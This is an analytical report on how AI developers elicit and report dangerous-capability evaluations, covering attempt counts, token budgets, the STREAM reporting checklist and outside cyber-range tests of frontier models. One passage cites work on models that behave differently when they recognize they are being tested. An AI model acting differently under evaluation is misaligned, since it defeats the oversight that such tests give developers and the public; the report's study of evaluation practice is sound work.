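Stein-Perlman called his examples cherry-picked, and some were weaker than this one. He thought Google DeepMind's elicitation on its cybersecurity tests was probably poor, largely because the company's model card hardly mentioned it. But he had also heard that Google DeepMind allowed at least ten attempts per challenge, which the card did not mention. So a developer may have done elicitation well even if it disclosed nothing about it.

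### One attempt or several

The number of attempts a model is allowed can greatly change its score. Stein-Perlman reported in June 2025 that Google DeepMind first scored its model at about 0.15 on its AI research test, using a single attempt, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. This increase was proportionally larger than the gap between Anthropic and METR.

He also criticized Anthropic for switching in the other direction. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. It reasoned that if a model passes a task 10% of the time, someone can probably get it to pass far more often without much trouble. For Sonnet 3.7, it used pass@1 instead.

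Anthropic tested Sonnet 3.7 on 42 coding tasks that it expected to take an engineer more than an hour. The "one attempt" score is an average over 20 runs, in which the model passed a mean of 9.65 tasks, or 23%, against a threshold of 50%.

That average is compatible with very different results over ten attempts. If the model always solved the same ten or so tasks and never solved the others, its pass@10 would also be about 23%. If it had a 23% chance on every task, its pass@10 would be about 93% (1 − 0.77¹⁰). The 50% threshold falls between these two figures. Since Anthropic already had 20 runs, it could have reported pass@10 without further runs.

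In another of Anthropic's tests, the model had to write an efficient program to remove near-duplicate entries from a file. Anthropic's threshold was a 20% success rate, and Sonnet 3.7 passed 4 of 30 trials, just over 13%. At Sonnet 3.7's rate, a model would succeed at least once in ten tries about 76% of the time.

Extra attempts should count if the user can recognize a good one. Someone who wants faster code can time ten versions and keep the fastest, but someone who wants a correct forecast of how a new model will behave can't tell which of ten forecasts to believe. Most tests of AI research ability use tasks like speeding up code because they are easy to score, so a realistic user could benefit from several attempts on them.

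In one run, Anthropic asked the model to speed up a program for training a language model. The model made the program more than seven times as fast, compared with about four times for the reference solution. It then kept making changes, broke its working version, and finished with a program slower than the original. A tester who scored only the final version would have recorded a failure, even though a user could have saved the faster version and had an excellent result. Anthropic plotted the best speedup in each run, so the model got credit for the faster version on this test.

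There is a decent argument for pass@1, though. Anthropic's threshold concerned a model that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, and a researcher who gets one task in ten right needs someone else to find the nine mistakes. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed with him about this, and said he could not yet state that person's view to their satisfaction. The stronger objection to pass@1 is one Anthropic made earlier, that an ability that appears in 10% of runs may be close to appearing in most of them.

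The dispute is mainly about tests of AI research. In the cybersecurity tests described in the same card, Anthropic gave Sonnet 3.7 between 5 and 30 attempts at each challenge. An attacker can usually tell right away whether an attempt has worked.

### Budgets that end a run too early

Testers also limit how long each attempt can last, usually in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Until late 2025 these limits made little difference, because extra tokens rarely helped a model that was stuck. But in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular reported that models released since November 2025 could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed.

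AISI let its models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after passing 10 million tokens, so a test with a 10-million-token limit would have recorded those tasks as failures. Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A developer can therefore nearly always raise a score by allowing more tokens, but each further gain of the same size takes twice as many additional tokens as the last.

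At these levels, cost is a weak reason not to test at full strength. Runs at AISI's limit cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. At the average price, 30 runs of each of 20 tasks would cost about $6,000. But some of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 per run, and AISI warned that the total rises quickly with many tasks and repeats.

Later that year, AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the result beyond cybersecurity. When the institute raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on software engineering tasks rose by about 25%. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's performance leveled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work by running code or testing an exploit. Attacking a network provides that kind of feedback, so a test with a small budget is especially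 weak evidence that a model can't hack.

A fixed token limit affects long tasks the most. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. If the dental network were much larger, a model might stop at three of its five milestones because it ran out of tokens, and it would get the same score as a model that couldn't work out the next step. A developer could distinguish these cases by reporting how many failed runs hit the limit.

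The number of tokens a model can use has a large effect on summary measures. AISI estimates how long a cybersecurity task can be, in human working time, for the best models to complete it with an 80% success rate. That estimate was about 2 hours when models could use 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours when they could use 50 million.

Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so a comparison that gives both models a small token budget may hide much of the newer one's improvement. This weakens a common safety argument. Developers often argue that a model is safe because it is only slightly better than one they have already released. OpenAI reasoned this way about GPT-5.5's ability to improve AI systems, noting only modest gains over its predecessor.

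AISI acknowledged that this evidence came from too few runs to estimate success rates precisely and did not fully separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it. AISI also cited METR results suggesting that larger budgets stop helping on some software tasks. In Google DeepMind's cybersecurity tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro even did significantly worse with Deep Think, a mode that uses more computing for reasoning, than without it. Testers therefore have to try several setups and report the best, as METR advised in 2024.

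### Whether a lower bound can support an inability claim

OpenAI has largely conceded that its tests understate what its models can do. It described its results as lower bounds in the o3 card and framed its capability tests the same way a year later in the GPT-5.5 card, according to the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI also concluded that the model had no plausible chance of reaching the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

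A lower bound can't rule out a higher score, so OpenAI would need a separate reason to think that better elicitation could not raise the score to the threshold.

Past cases give some idea of how far a measured score should fall below the threshold. Scores differed by a factor of 2.4 on RE-Bench, 4.8 in Google DeepMind's rescoring, and 20 on Meta's test. On Anthropic's coding tasks, the threshold was only 2.2 times the measured score. None of these factors carries over to another test, and critics collected the worst examples. Still, a developer with a margin of about two should explain why it expects that to be enough.

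METR's July 2026 note on ability metrics suggests a better way to make the argument. It treats a model's score as a function of how much testers spend on running the model. If the score levels off at fairly low spending, a single score is adequate for most purposes. If it keeps rising, testers can report how steeply it rises, or how much it costs to reach a chosen score. For the dental practice, they might find that a 50% chance of stealing the records costs $4,000. That would be far more useful than "the model failed", because a reader could compare the cost with what a thief might spend. If no run succeeded, the testers could say only that the cost was higher than the largest amount they had tried.

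METR's framework also treats picking the best of several attempts as one way of using a model. Testers add the cost of every attempt to the total, so they can compare one $100 run with ten $10 runs, which neither pass@1 nor pass@10 allows.

Such a curve is hard to measure because a model may plan differently for a week of work than for a day. The first day of a long run may therefore not show what the model would do with only one day. METR thinks testers should ideally tell the model its budget and how they will score its work.

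Even a flat curve would cover only the methods the testers tried. A better tool could raise the whole curve after release, when thousands of users start experimenting. Anyone who steals a model's weights can also train it further. To account for this, METR's older guidelines were meant to measure what a model could do after a plausible amount of later improvement, and they required evaluators to state that their safety margin was large enough.

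A lower bound can still support a limited claim, which Barnett and Thiergart allowed in principle, that attackers will get no more out of the model than the testers did. But that claim is hard to defend if attackers can easily outspend the testers. At AISI's average price per attempt, a criminal with $10,000 could make about a thousand attempts, whereas OpenAI ran each scenario in its cyber range only 16 or 30 times.

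The EU's code of practice similarly requires companies that sign it to use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both the capabilities of likely misusers and the way people will use the model.

### What companies disclose about elicitation

The Future of Life Institute's index includes an indicator for elicitation, which concerns how clearly a company explains its methods. The July 2026 edition lists these disclosures for the companies' flagship models:

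| Company and model | Extra computing or attempts | Tools | Version with fewer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Extended reasoning in most biology tests, ten trials per Cybench challenge | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Pass@12 from 16 runs on capture-the-flag challenges | Yes | Yes, given to outside testers |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Deep Think in all risk areas | Yes, mostly described in the report on an earlier model | None listed |
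| Meta, Muse Spark | Pass@1 to pass@30 on Cybench, ten runs per AI research task | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None listed | None listed | Yes |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | None listed | None listed | None listed |

Disclosure has improved at two of these companies. In its July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of elicitation methods from either Google DeepMind or Meta. A year later, Meta gave one of the most detailed accounts, including how it condensed the model's records of long tasks to fit in the model's memory. Meta also said that it had run its most sensitive biology tests without external tools, and that the results were therefore lower bounds.

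The institute names fine-tuning, or further training, as a way to reveal hidden abilities, but none of the nine entries mentions training a model for the dangerous task itself. Few ordinary users would do such training, but a state that had stolen the weights might.

Even companies that disclose a lot can have weaknesses in their testing. Anthropic ran Opus 4.7's cybersecurity tests with extended reasoning turned off and effort at the default setting, although it gave the model a separate tool for thinking between steps. These settings hardly mattered on Cybench, where the model succeeded 96% of the time. But AISI's results suggest that more compute might have raised its score on harder tests, where it still failed often.

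The indicator can't measure how good the elicitation was, and the institute says it has to take the companies' reports as truthful. Even a clear description of the elicitation may settle little. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic said that for its tests of AI research it gave the model tools, refined prompts by studying failures, included worked examples, varied the length of the context, and added self-reflection and external memory. The list is good, but it doesn't explain why METR got more than twice the score from an older model. To understand that, readers would need to know how much each technique had raised the score and whether the score was still rising when Anthropic stopped.

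## Whether reports say what result would change the conclusion

Even when a test is well run, with strong elicitation and plenty of runs, the developer has to decide how low a score must be to support a claim of inability. Readers need to know that threshold to check the claim. Stein-Perlman's central complaint in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025) was that model cards gave results and a verdict but usually not the reasoning that connected them. He wanted companies to explain how they interpreted their results and what would change their minds, and he thought this should be easy.

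### Verdicts without a cutoff

One of Google's thresholds covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols that have both peaceful and harmful uses, enough to substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. *Gemini 2.5*, Google's 2025 technical report, accepted that Gemini 2.5 Pro might lower barriers at several stages of such a project, but placed the model below the threshold because it did not yet "consistently or completely" enable progress through key bottleneck stages.

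This wording makes the verdict hard to test. Suppose a company said the same about the dental practice, and the model then stole the records in 1 run out of 30. The verdict would be wrong if it meant that the model can't complete the task. If it meant that the model can't do so consistently, it would stay right until the model succeeded nearly every time. Neither reading matches the threshold, which is about significant help. A model that reliably got a thief past three of the five steps would help a great deal, even if it never completed the task.

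Google's published scores don't show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm. The company reasoned that a model that can't answer its multiple-choice questions is less likely to be able to cause such harm, because the knowledge they test is necessary but not sufficient. The argument is sound but applies only to low scores, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored significantly higher than earlier Gemini models on every test. Google's conclusion therefore depends on open-ended questions, whose answers experts assessed qualitatively. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman had already identified this testing as the apparent crux and complained that the company shared no details of it.

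Google was clearer about cybersecurity. It explained that poor results on its older capture-the-flag challenges would rule out the ability to fully automate attacks, but not the ability to make human attackers faster, because the challenges don't cover every phase of an attack. It did not say what counts as poor. Across its two sets of challenges, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 25 of 41 medium ones and 7 of 25 hard ones, and Google based its conclusion about automation on the model's failure to consistently complete roughly half of the challenges. But the threshold concerns attacks on organizations with limited security, and Google set the hard challenges at the level of an experienced professional, so failing them is weak evidence that a model couldn't attack a poorly secured organization.

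Google also sets alert thresholds, which are lower marks meant to show that a model is approaching the actual threshold. It described the alert threshold for AI research as a particular average score on RE-Bench, set above human performance because it expected these short, self-contained tasks to be especially easy for AI. Stein-Perlman wanted to see this kind of reasoning, but Google did not give the score.

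Google had no dedicated test for another threshold, which concerns models that substantially speed up AI development. It concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "likely" below that threshold because the model had not reached the alert threshold for fully automating AI research. In cybersecurity, Google had rejected the same reasoning, that a model that performs poorly on its own would be of little help to people.

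In the o3 card, OpenAI concluded that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges and could not solve realistic cyber ranges without solver code. Stein-Perlman pointed out that Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent, had scored 70% on the professional challenges without using the internet. That score was fairly reassuring if "sufficiently" meant 90%, but if it meant 60%, Deep Research had already passed the threshold.

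The second part looks more like a real condition, since a model that solved the ranges unaided would seem to refute the verdict. But OpenAI kept GPT-5.2-Codex below the High threshold even though it later passed both original scenarios. That may have been the right decision, but nobody could have predicted it from the April 2025 card.

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. According to Stein-Perlman, of the four tests it reported, o3 was close to the ceiling on one and matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. He thought these results seemed to indicate a dangerous capability and certainly did not rule one out. OpenAI did not explain why a model that answered as well as an expert had not yet reached that capability.

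Anthropic ran Opus 4 on three large cyber ranges, which it considered its most realistic test of autonomous cyber risk, but reported only "generally higher performance" than Sonnet 3.7. This was its least informative result. Stein-Perlman noticed that Sonnet 3.7 had passed two of the three, so Opus 4 must have done well. Anthropic did not run Sonnet 4 on these ranges, although its verdict covered both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

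Anthropic came closer to stating what result would change its conclusion with nine challenges that involved breaking into insecure software on a remote server. It called them "effective rule-out evaluations" because a model without these skills probably couldn't carry out an attack alone or help an expert much. Opus 4 solved five of the nine. To judge whether that score rules out the danger, readers need to know what score would be too high.

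One of Stein-Perlman's footnotes describes the oddest case. Anthropic tested its models on part of LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of biology research tasks. In the card for Sonnet 3.7, it declared the test saturated, meaning that scores had become too high to be useful, and said the test could no longer validly rule out danger. In the next card, for the Claude 4 models, it used the test again and reported that the models were below the threshold, without mentioning its earlier judgment. Stein-Perlman allowed that companies might have good unpublished reasons for some such decisions. Perhaps Anthropic had changed the questions. But anyone who read only the later card would have been reassured by the result without knowing that Anthropic had recently rejected the test for this purpose.

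Stein-Perlman picked his own examples, but a broader survey found a similar gap. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports by developers and outside testers on evaluations of frontier systems. Eighteen acknowledged limitations, but only twelve stated any assumptions, such as how a test relates to real-world outcomes or what counts as good performance. None of the twelve covered their assumptions comprehensively.

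### What the STREAM standard asks for

In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues turned complaints like these into a checklist called STREAM. The three lead authors each wrote a draft, building on co-author Luca Righetti's earlier checklist for reports on weapons-related tests. They merged the drafts and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Five people then scored two model cards with a near-final version to check whether different readers would give similar grades.

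Version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What a card should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat behind the test, the scores that would rule the capability in or out, a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, the origin of the answer key, how graders worked |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards switched on, the methods used to bring out its ability |
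| Performance | 3 | Average or best scores, uncertainty and number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human scores for comparison, or a reason for leaving them out |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, expected progress, time for review, disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, because a test may use human graders or automated ones. A card earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion that applies.

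The criterion closest to Stein-Perlman's complaint applies to individual tests. For half a point, the developer must say whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. For a full point, it must give the score ranges that would count as such evidence, justify them briefly, and say whether it chose them before or after running the test. Results are called "rule-in" or "rule-out" if they give high confidence that the capability is or is not present at a concerning level.

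The score that rules a capability out need not be the score that rules it in. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer uses an easy multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which science undergraduates average 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks an expert's skill. Because the test is easy, no score on it can show that a model has that skill, so the developer has to do further testing on any model that scores above 60%.

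The falsification criterion applies to the conclusion as a whole. The developer must say what evidence would have significantly changed it and, for a full point, whether it had registered those conditions beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. In another invented example, the developer tells the British and American government institutes before testing that any three of five findings would raise the model's risk rating. One finding is that the model beats the average human expert on at least two benchmarks, and another is that it improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. Developers may change their minds later if they acknowledge it. The criterion is meant to stop them from changing the conditions to suit the results, which is tempting when a product launch depends on those results.

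Poor elicitation can push a score below any cutoff, so the elicitation criterion requires a report to describe the prompts, tools and surrounding software, and, for a full point, the limits on time or tokens. The uncertainty criterion requires an interval or similar measure and the number of runs. Another criterion covers how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, since some teams have reportedly had only days or hours.

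Version 1 covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological capabilities, but McCaslin and colleagues expect extending it to cybersecurity to be relatively straightforward. The criteria on uncertainty and falsification would need little change, but a version for milestone tests would also have to require reports to state what the hints revealed, which necessary steps were not scored, and whether any runs began partway through the task.

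For the dental practice, a usable condition might read: "We will conclude that the model cannot rob a small office network unaided if it fails all 300 runs with a limit of 50 million tokens. We will withdraw that conclusion if it succeeds even once, or if it reaches step 4 in more than 15 runs." An outsider could dispute those numbers much more easily than the phrase "consistently or completely".

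### Three cards graded

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Righetti applied the standard to three cards from that spring, for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three graders had helped to write STREAM, so they were using their own criteria, which the companies had not seen when they wrote the cards. To keep the grades fair, they say, two of them separately graded every applicable criterion for most tests and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. Only one of them made the first assessment of the Gemini card, for lack of time. Before finalizing the grades, they sent them to each company's safety team and considered any objections.

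At least one card fully met eight of the 23 criteria in the summary. Cards only partly met another eight, and no card met the other seven, even partly.

The figure of 16 makes the individual cards look better than they are, because it combines the best reporting from all three. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. The auditors had also chosen cards that were among the most detailed of their time, and some other companies published too little to grade.

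No card contained a sample question, full elicitation details, or concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusions. The lack of such conditions is the best support for Stein-Perlman's complaint, because the auditors looked for them systematically. This finding covers only chemical and biological tests, though the cyber verdicts above have the same fault.

Anthropic came closest to meeting the falsification criterion because it published thresholds for many of its tests. It did not explain how the thresholds combined, so a reader could not tell what it would have concluded if a model had exceeded, say, two out of seven. OpenAI uses what it calls "indicative thresholds" internally but did not include them in its card.

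Much of the missing information would have been easy to add. Google gave intervals for its virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no intervals. When the auditors added human scores to Google's chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the others. The virology comparison was uneven because the humans had taken a harder version of the test. Google's own chart compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so it showed progress but not how close the model was to expert performance.

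The same SecureBio virology test, which measures how well a model troubleshoots laboratory protocols, shows how much a result can depend on question format. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question. o1 and o3 both scored 59%, so OpenAI's card showed no progress between them. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio ran both models on that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

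The auditors suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling. OpenAI had also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the format may not explain the whole difference. SecureBio's recommendation came out after the card, so OpenAI can't fairly be blamed for ignoring it, and OpenAI did state which format it had used. But a cutoff has to specify the format, because both models would have been above a 50% cutoff on one version and below it on the other.

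### Reasons for leaving the condition out

Some details of these tests would be dangerous to publish, and others would be useful to competitors. McCaslin and colleagues accept this, and let a developer withhold sensitive material without losing points if an independent body has seen it and provides a statement for the card. Anthropic did part of this for Opus 4 when it committed to giving the American and British government institutes a minimally redacted copy of its capabilities report. That allows experts to check the reasoning, but the public benefits only if the experts report whether it supports the conclusion.

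Security is a good reason to withhold a pathogen's name or a working exploit, and sometimes elicitation methods, but not a cutoff, because knowing a threshold such as "below 60%" would not help a terrorist. Security also doesn't require withholding every sample question. In 2024 OpenAI published some with the sensitive parts removed, and the auditors argue that publishing a single question carries little risk of spoiling a private test.

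A better defense for companies is that they need to use overall judgment. A model might exceed a cutoff because the questions had leaked into its training data, or stay below it because of a software fault. In such cases, a company that followed a fixed rule would make a worse decision than one that used its judgment. The auditors agree that holistic approaches can be justified. They suggest that companies publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk, without committing to act on it. A company could then override its indicators but would have to explain why. This seems a modest request, and it would have been useful when OpenAI's models began to solve the ranges unaided.

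*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 25% for outside validation of its risk models because only an internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews and approves them. If insiders choose which threats to consider and then weigh the evidence by overall judgment, a published condition for changing the conclusion is one of the few things outsiders can hold them to.

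Stein-Perlman himself did not expect the results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or on their decisions about training and release, and he was unsure whether they helped governments. If he is right, better reasoning in model cards would have little effect beyond improving the cards themselves.

Some evidence counts against his view. Anthropic reported in its *System card* (2025) for the Claude 4 models that it could not rule out that Opus 4 would give a dangerous level of help with weapons, and it released the model with stronger safeguards. It released Sonnet 4 under the weaker standard it had used for Sonnet 3.7, and cited the same set of evaluations for both decisions. When Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, Google began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

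These decisions had drawbacks for the companies and were consistent with the results. But outsiders cannot tell whether a somewhat different score would have changed either decision, because neither company had published the score at which its decision would change. Companies could answer Stein-Perlman's doubt most convincingly by publishing such conditions in advance and acting on them when a model met them.

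### Cards and reporting duties since the audit

The auditors had the impression that model cards were becoming more detailed, and some later cards support it. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* has a section on biological tests titled "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations", after the next safety level in the company's policy, which at least makes the purpose of those tests explicit. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, a separate document on its safety framework, describes how the company identifies scenarios in which the model could plausibly give an attacker meaningful help. This partly explains what the tests are for, which is the first item on the STREAM checklist.

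In 2026, Anthropic relied heavily on comparisons between its own models. It concluded that the catastrophic risk from releasing Opus 4.8 remained low, and noted that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. It gave Sonnet 5 cyber safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because Sonnet 5 was less capable than either and much less capable than Mythos 5.

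This kind of argument does imply a condition, since Anthropic could not have made it if Opus 4.8 had outscored Mythos Preview on the same tests. But it depends on the case for the stronger model, which still needs a condition of its own. McCaslin and colleagues had warned of a ratchet effect, in which developers compare each model with an increasingly capable one and lose sight of the absolute level of danger. If each model is only slightly more capable than its predecessor, each one looks safe by comparison, even after ten such steps.

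Anthropic's vague wording also persisted. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi quoted the company's claim in July 2026 that the model's cyber capabilities were "generally stronger" than those of Opus 4.8. thezvi also objected to treating some of the model's failures in research experiments as limits on its ability. In one case, the model wasted eight hours of a 24-hour study that cost $10,000, and thezvi argued that no smart user would have watched without stepping in. A developer stating what result would change its conclusion would have to specify whether a failure like that counts.

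In biology, performance below that of human experts has largely stopped being a useful threshold for ruling out risk, though the auditors had called it a natural one. In April 2026, SecureBio found that pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 exceeded all expert human scores on its tests of biological knowledge. A developer can't use those tests to rule out risk from such a model, so it needs harder tests with new cutoffs or has to stop claiming that the risk is ruled out.

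Reports across the field still give few details about elicitation. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, an online collection of published benchmark results, lists 78% of them as missing at least one detail of the setup, most often the limit on the model's output length. The collection covers benchmarks in general, so the figure may not hold for dangerous-capability tests.

Official guidance has grown, but it is not binding. NIST took public comments until March 2026 on a draft about automated benchmark tests, written mainly for technical staff who run evaluations. Canada's industry department, ISED, published *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which advises evaluators to begin by stating an evaluation's purpose and the contexts in which people should use it.

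*The Evaluation Differential* (2026), which concerns models that may behave differently when they recognize a test, makes a more demanding proposal. For any claim about a threshold, the auditor must specify the threshold in advance and say whether a high or a low score indicates safety. The auditor then prints the developer's original claim beside a narrower one that the evidence supports, and explains the difference. For OpenAI's April 2025 verdict, the narrower claim might be that o3 did not finish two particular networks in the runs OpenAI made with its own tools.

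Legal duties have so far focused on matters other than what result would change a report's conclusion. Staufer and colleagues reviewed 21 governance frameworks, including laws and company policies, and found that most lacked guidance on rigorous reporting. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* is a later guide by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, to the risk reports that developers must produce under three regulatory frameworks, including the EU's code of practice. According to the guide, these reports cover a company's use of its own models and must describe its safeguards and any remaining risks. On that description, a developer could comply without naming a result that would have changed its conclusion.

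A bill introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026 would, judging by its full title, address independent evaluation and reporting. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) lists it as the FRONTIER Act. Axios reported the same month that the companies' voluntary commitments appeared to be weakening before governments had established a lasting alternative.

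## What outside testing has shown about developers' conclusions

Outsiders can sometimes check a developer's conclusion by testing the model themselves, even if the developer never said what would change that conclusion. What they learn depends on whether they use the same model and similar test conditions. Suppose a developer concludes that its model can't steal a dental practice's records. If a government institute runs the same model under similar conditions and it steals the records, the conclusion was wrong. If the developer's next model steals them six months later, the conclusion may have been right about the old model. If the old model succeeds only after a security firm gives it better tools and ten times the budget, the developer was wrong only if it had claimed more than it tested.

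Only rerunning the same model under similar conditions tests the original claim directly, and such reruns are rare. In the best-known case of an outsider getting a very different result, METR measured a much higher RE-Bench score for one of Anthropic's models than Anthropic had, but the higher score would not have changed Anthropic's conclusion. The best-documented case in cybersecurity involves GPT-5.6 Sol.

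### Two outside tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High rather than Critical in cybersecurity. The security company Irregular tested the same model, in cooperation with OpenAI and without the safeguards used in the public version. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives results from three sets of tasks:

- FrontierCyber has 197 challenges against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with its normal defenses. Nobody has planted a flaw, and the model learns only what it must achieve. It solved 19.
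- CyScenarioBench has 11 long scenarios that require a complete, multi-stage attack. The model solved 7 at least once, but succeeded in only 28% of attempts on average.
- Atomic Challenges are short tasks with a single objective. The model solved all 22 of the medium and hard ones at least once.

Irregular concluded that the model had clear limitations against hardened targets and could not reliably carry out many kinds of operations from start to finish. This agrees with OpenAI's conclusion.

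The model found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database server. The flaw lets someone with a read-only account run commands on the machine, and Irregular estimated that an experienced practitioner would need several days to find and exploit it. In another challenge, the model noticed a bug fix that developers had merged 55 minutes before the test began. It worked out that the installed version was still vulnerable, and it had a working attack within five hours of the fix.

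Nineteen successes out of 197 probably fall short of the "many hardened real-world critical systems" in OpenAI's definition of Critical, but the definition doesn't give a number. GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws, which reassured Irregular that Sol had not reached a new threshold. This comparison with an earlier model works only if OpenAI had classified GPT-5.5 correctly.

Irregular counts only complete successes in these headline figures, but it uses partial progress to rate difficulty. It estimates how hard each FrontierCyber challenge is before the runs, then adjusts the estimate based on how models performed, including how far they got when they failed. Irregular also reports FrontierCyber success rates for whichever surrounding software worked best, which suits a claim about what an attacker could achieve.

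Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a related method for long scenarios, in which experts rate how difficult each step would be for a human before any model is tested. In a worked example based on a Russian espionage group, the hardest of the ten steps are the seventh and eighth, rated 3.0 and 3.4, while the ninth is rated 0.8. A plain count would give 60% to a model that stops after six steps and 80% to one that stops after eight, without showing that only the second has completed the hardest steps. Weighting steps by difficulty improves on the unweighted milestones in the o3 card, but Irregular did not publish a difficulty profile for the four scenarios that Sol never solved, so readers can't tell where it got stuck.

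Irregular has a reason to stay on good terms with the developers it assesses. OpenAI calls it one of its external testing partners, and Irregular says leading AI companies use its earlier scoring system. Its account of Sol is unflattering to OpenAI's safety case, but the two companies are less independent of each other than their separate results would suggest.

Its figures for the same model have also moved. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a later assessment, lists lower averages for Sol on the Atomic Challenges:

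| Area | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, first assessment | GPT-5.6 Sol, later assessment | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking simulated networks | 100% | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 92% | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 54% | 56% | 51% | 52% |

Sol's averages fell by four to six points between the two assessments, but Sol and GPT-5.5 differed by only one or two points in the first. Differences of a point or two between models on this test therefore mean very little.

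### Counting steps on the institute's ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute offers a more independent check. One of its cyber ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute gives a model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, then plots the average number of steps completed against the tokens spent. Readers can see how far a model gets and whether it was still advancing when the budget ran out.

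The average number of steps completed can hide the most important change. According to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and had never finished. If each completed run counted as 32 steps, Mythos Preview's seven failed runs averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6's average, and most of the overall gain came from the three completed runs. The average rose from half the steps to about two-thirds, while the share of runs that took over the network rose from zero to 30%.

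The institute doesn't deduct points for triggering security alerts, so a high step count may overstate the threat to a company that watches its network.

Results from only ten runs can also vary considerably by chance. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range six times out of ten, up from three. Two versions that both had a 45% success rate would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 runs. That is better evidence of an improvement, although the earlier version might also have finished it if given more runs.

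### Zero Energy and the life of a failed test

The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. It follows many good security practices and, unlike earlier ranges, contains no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, gives the outcome for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the other two succeeded in every completed run:

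| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains.

A gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. Twelve successes in a row put GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate above about 78%, at one-sided 95% confidence. If Sol also had 12 attempts, failing every time puts its rate below about 22%.

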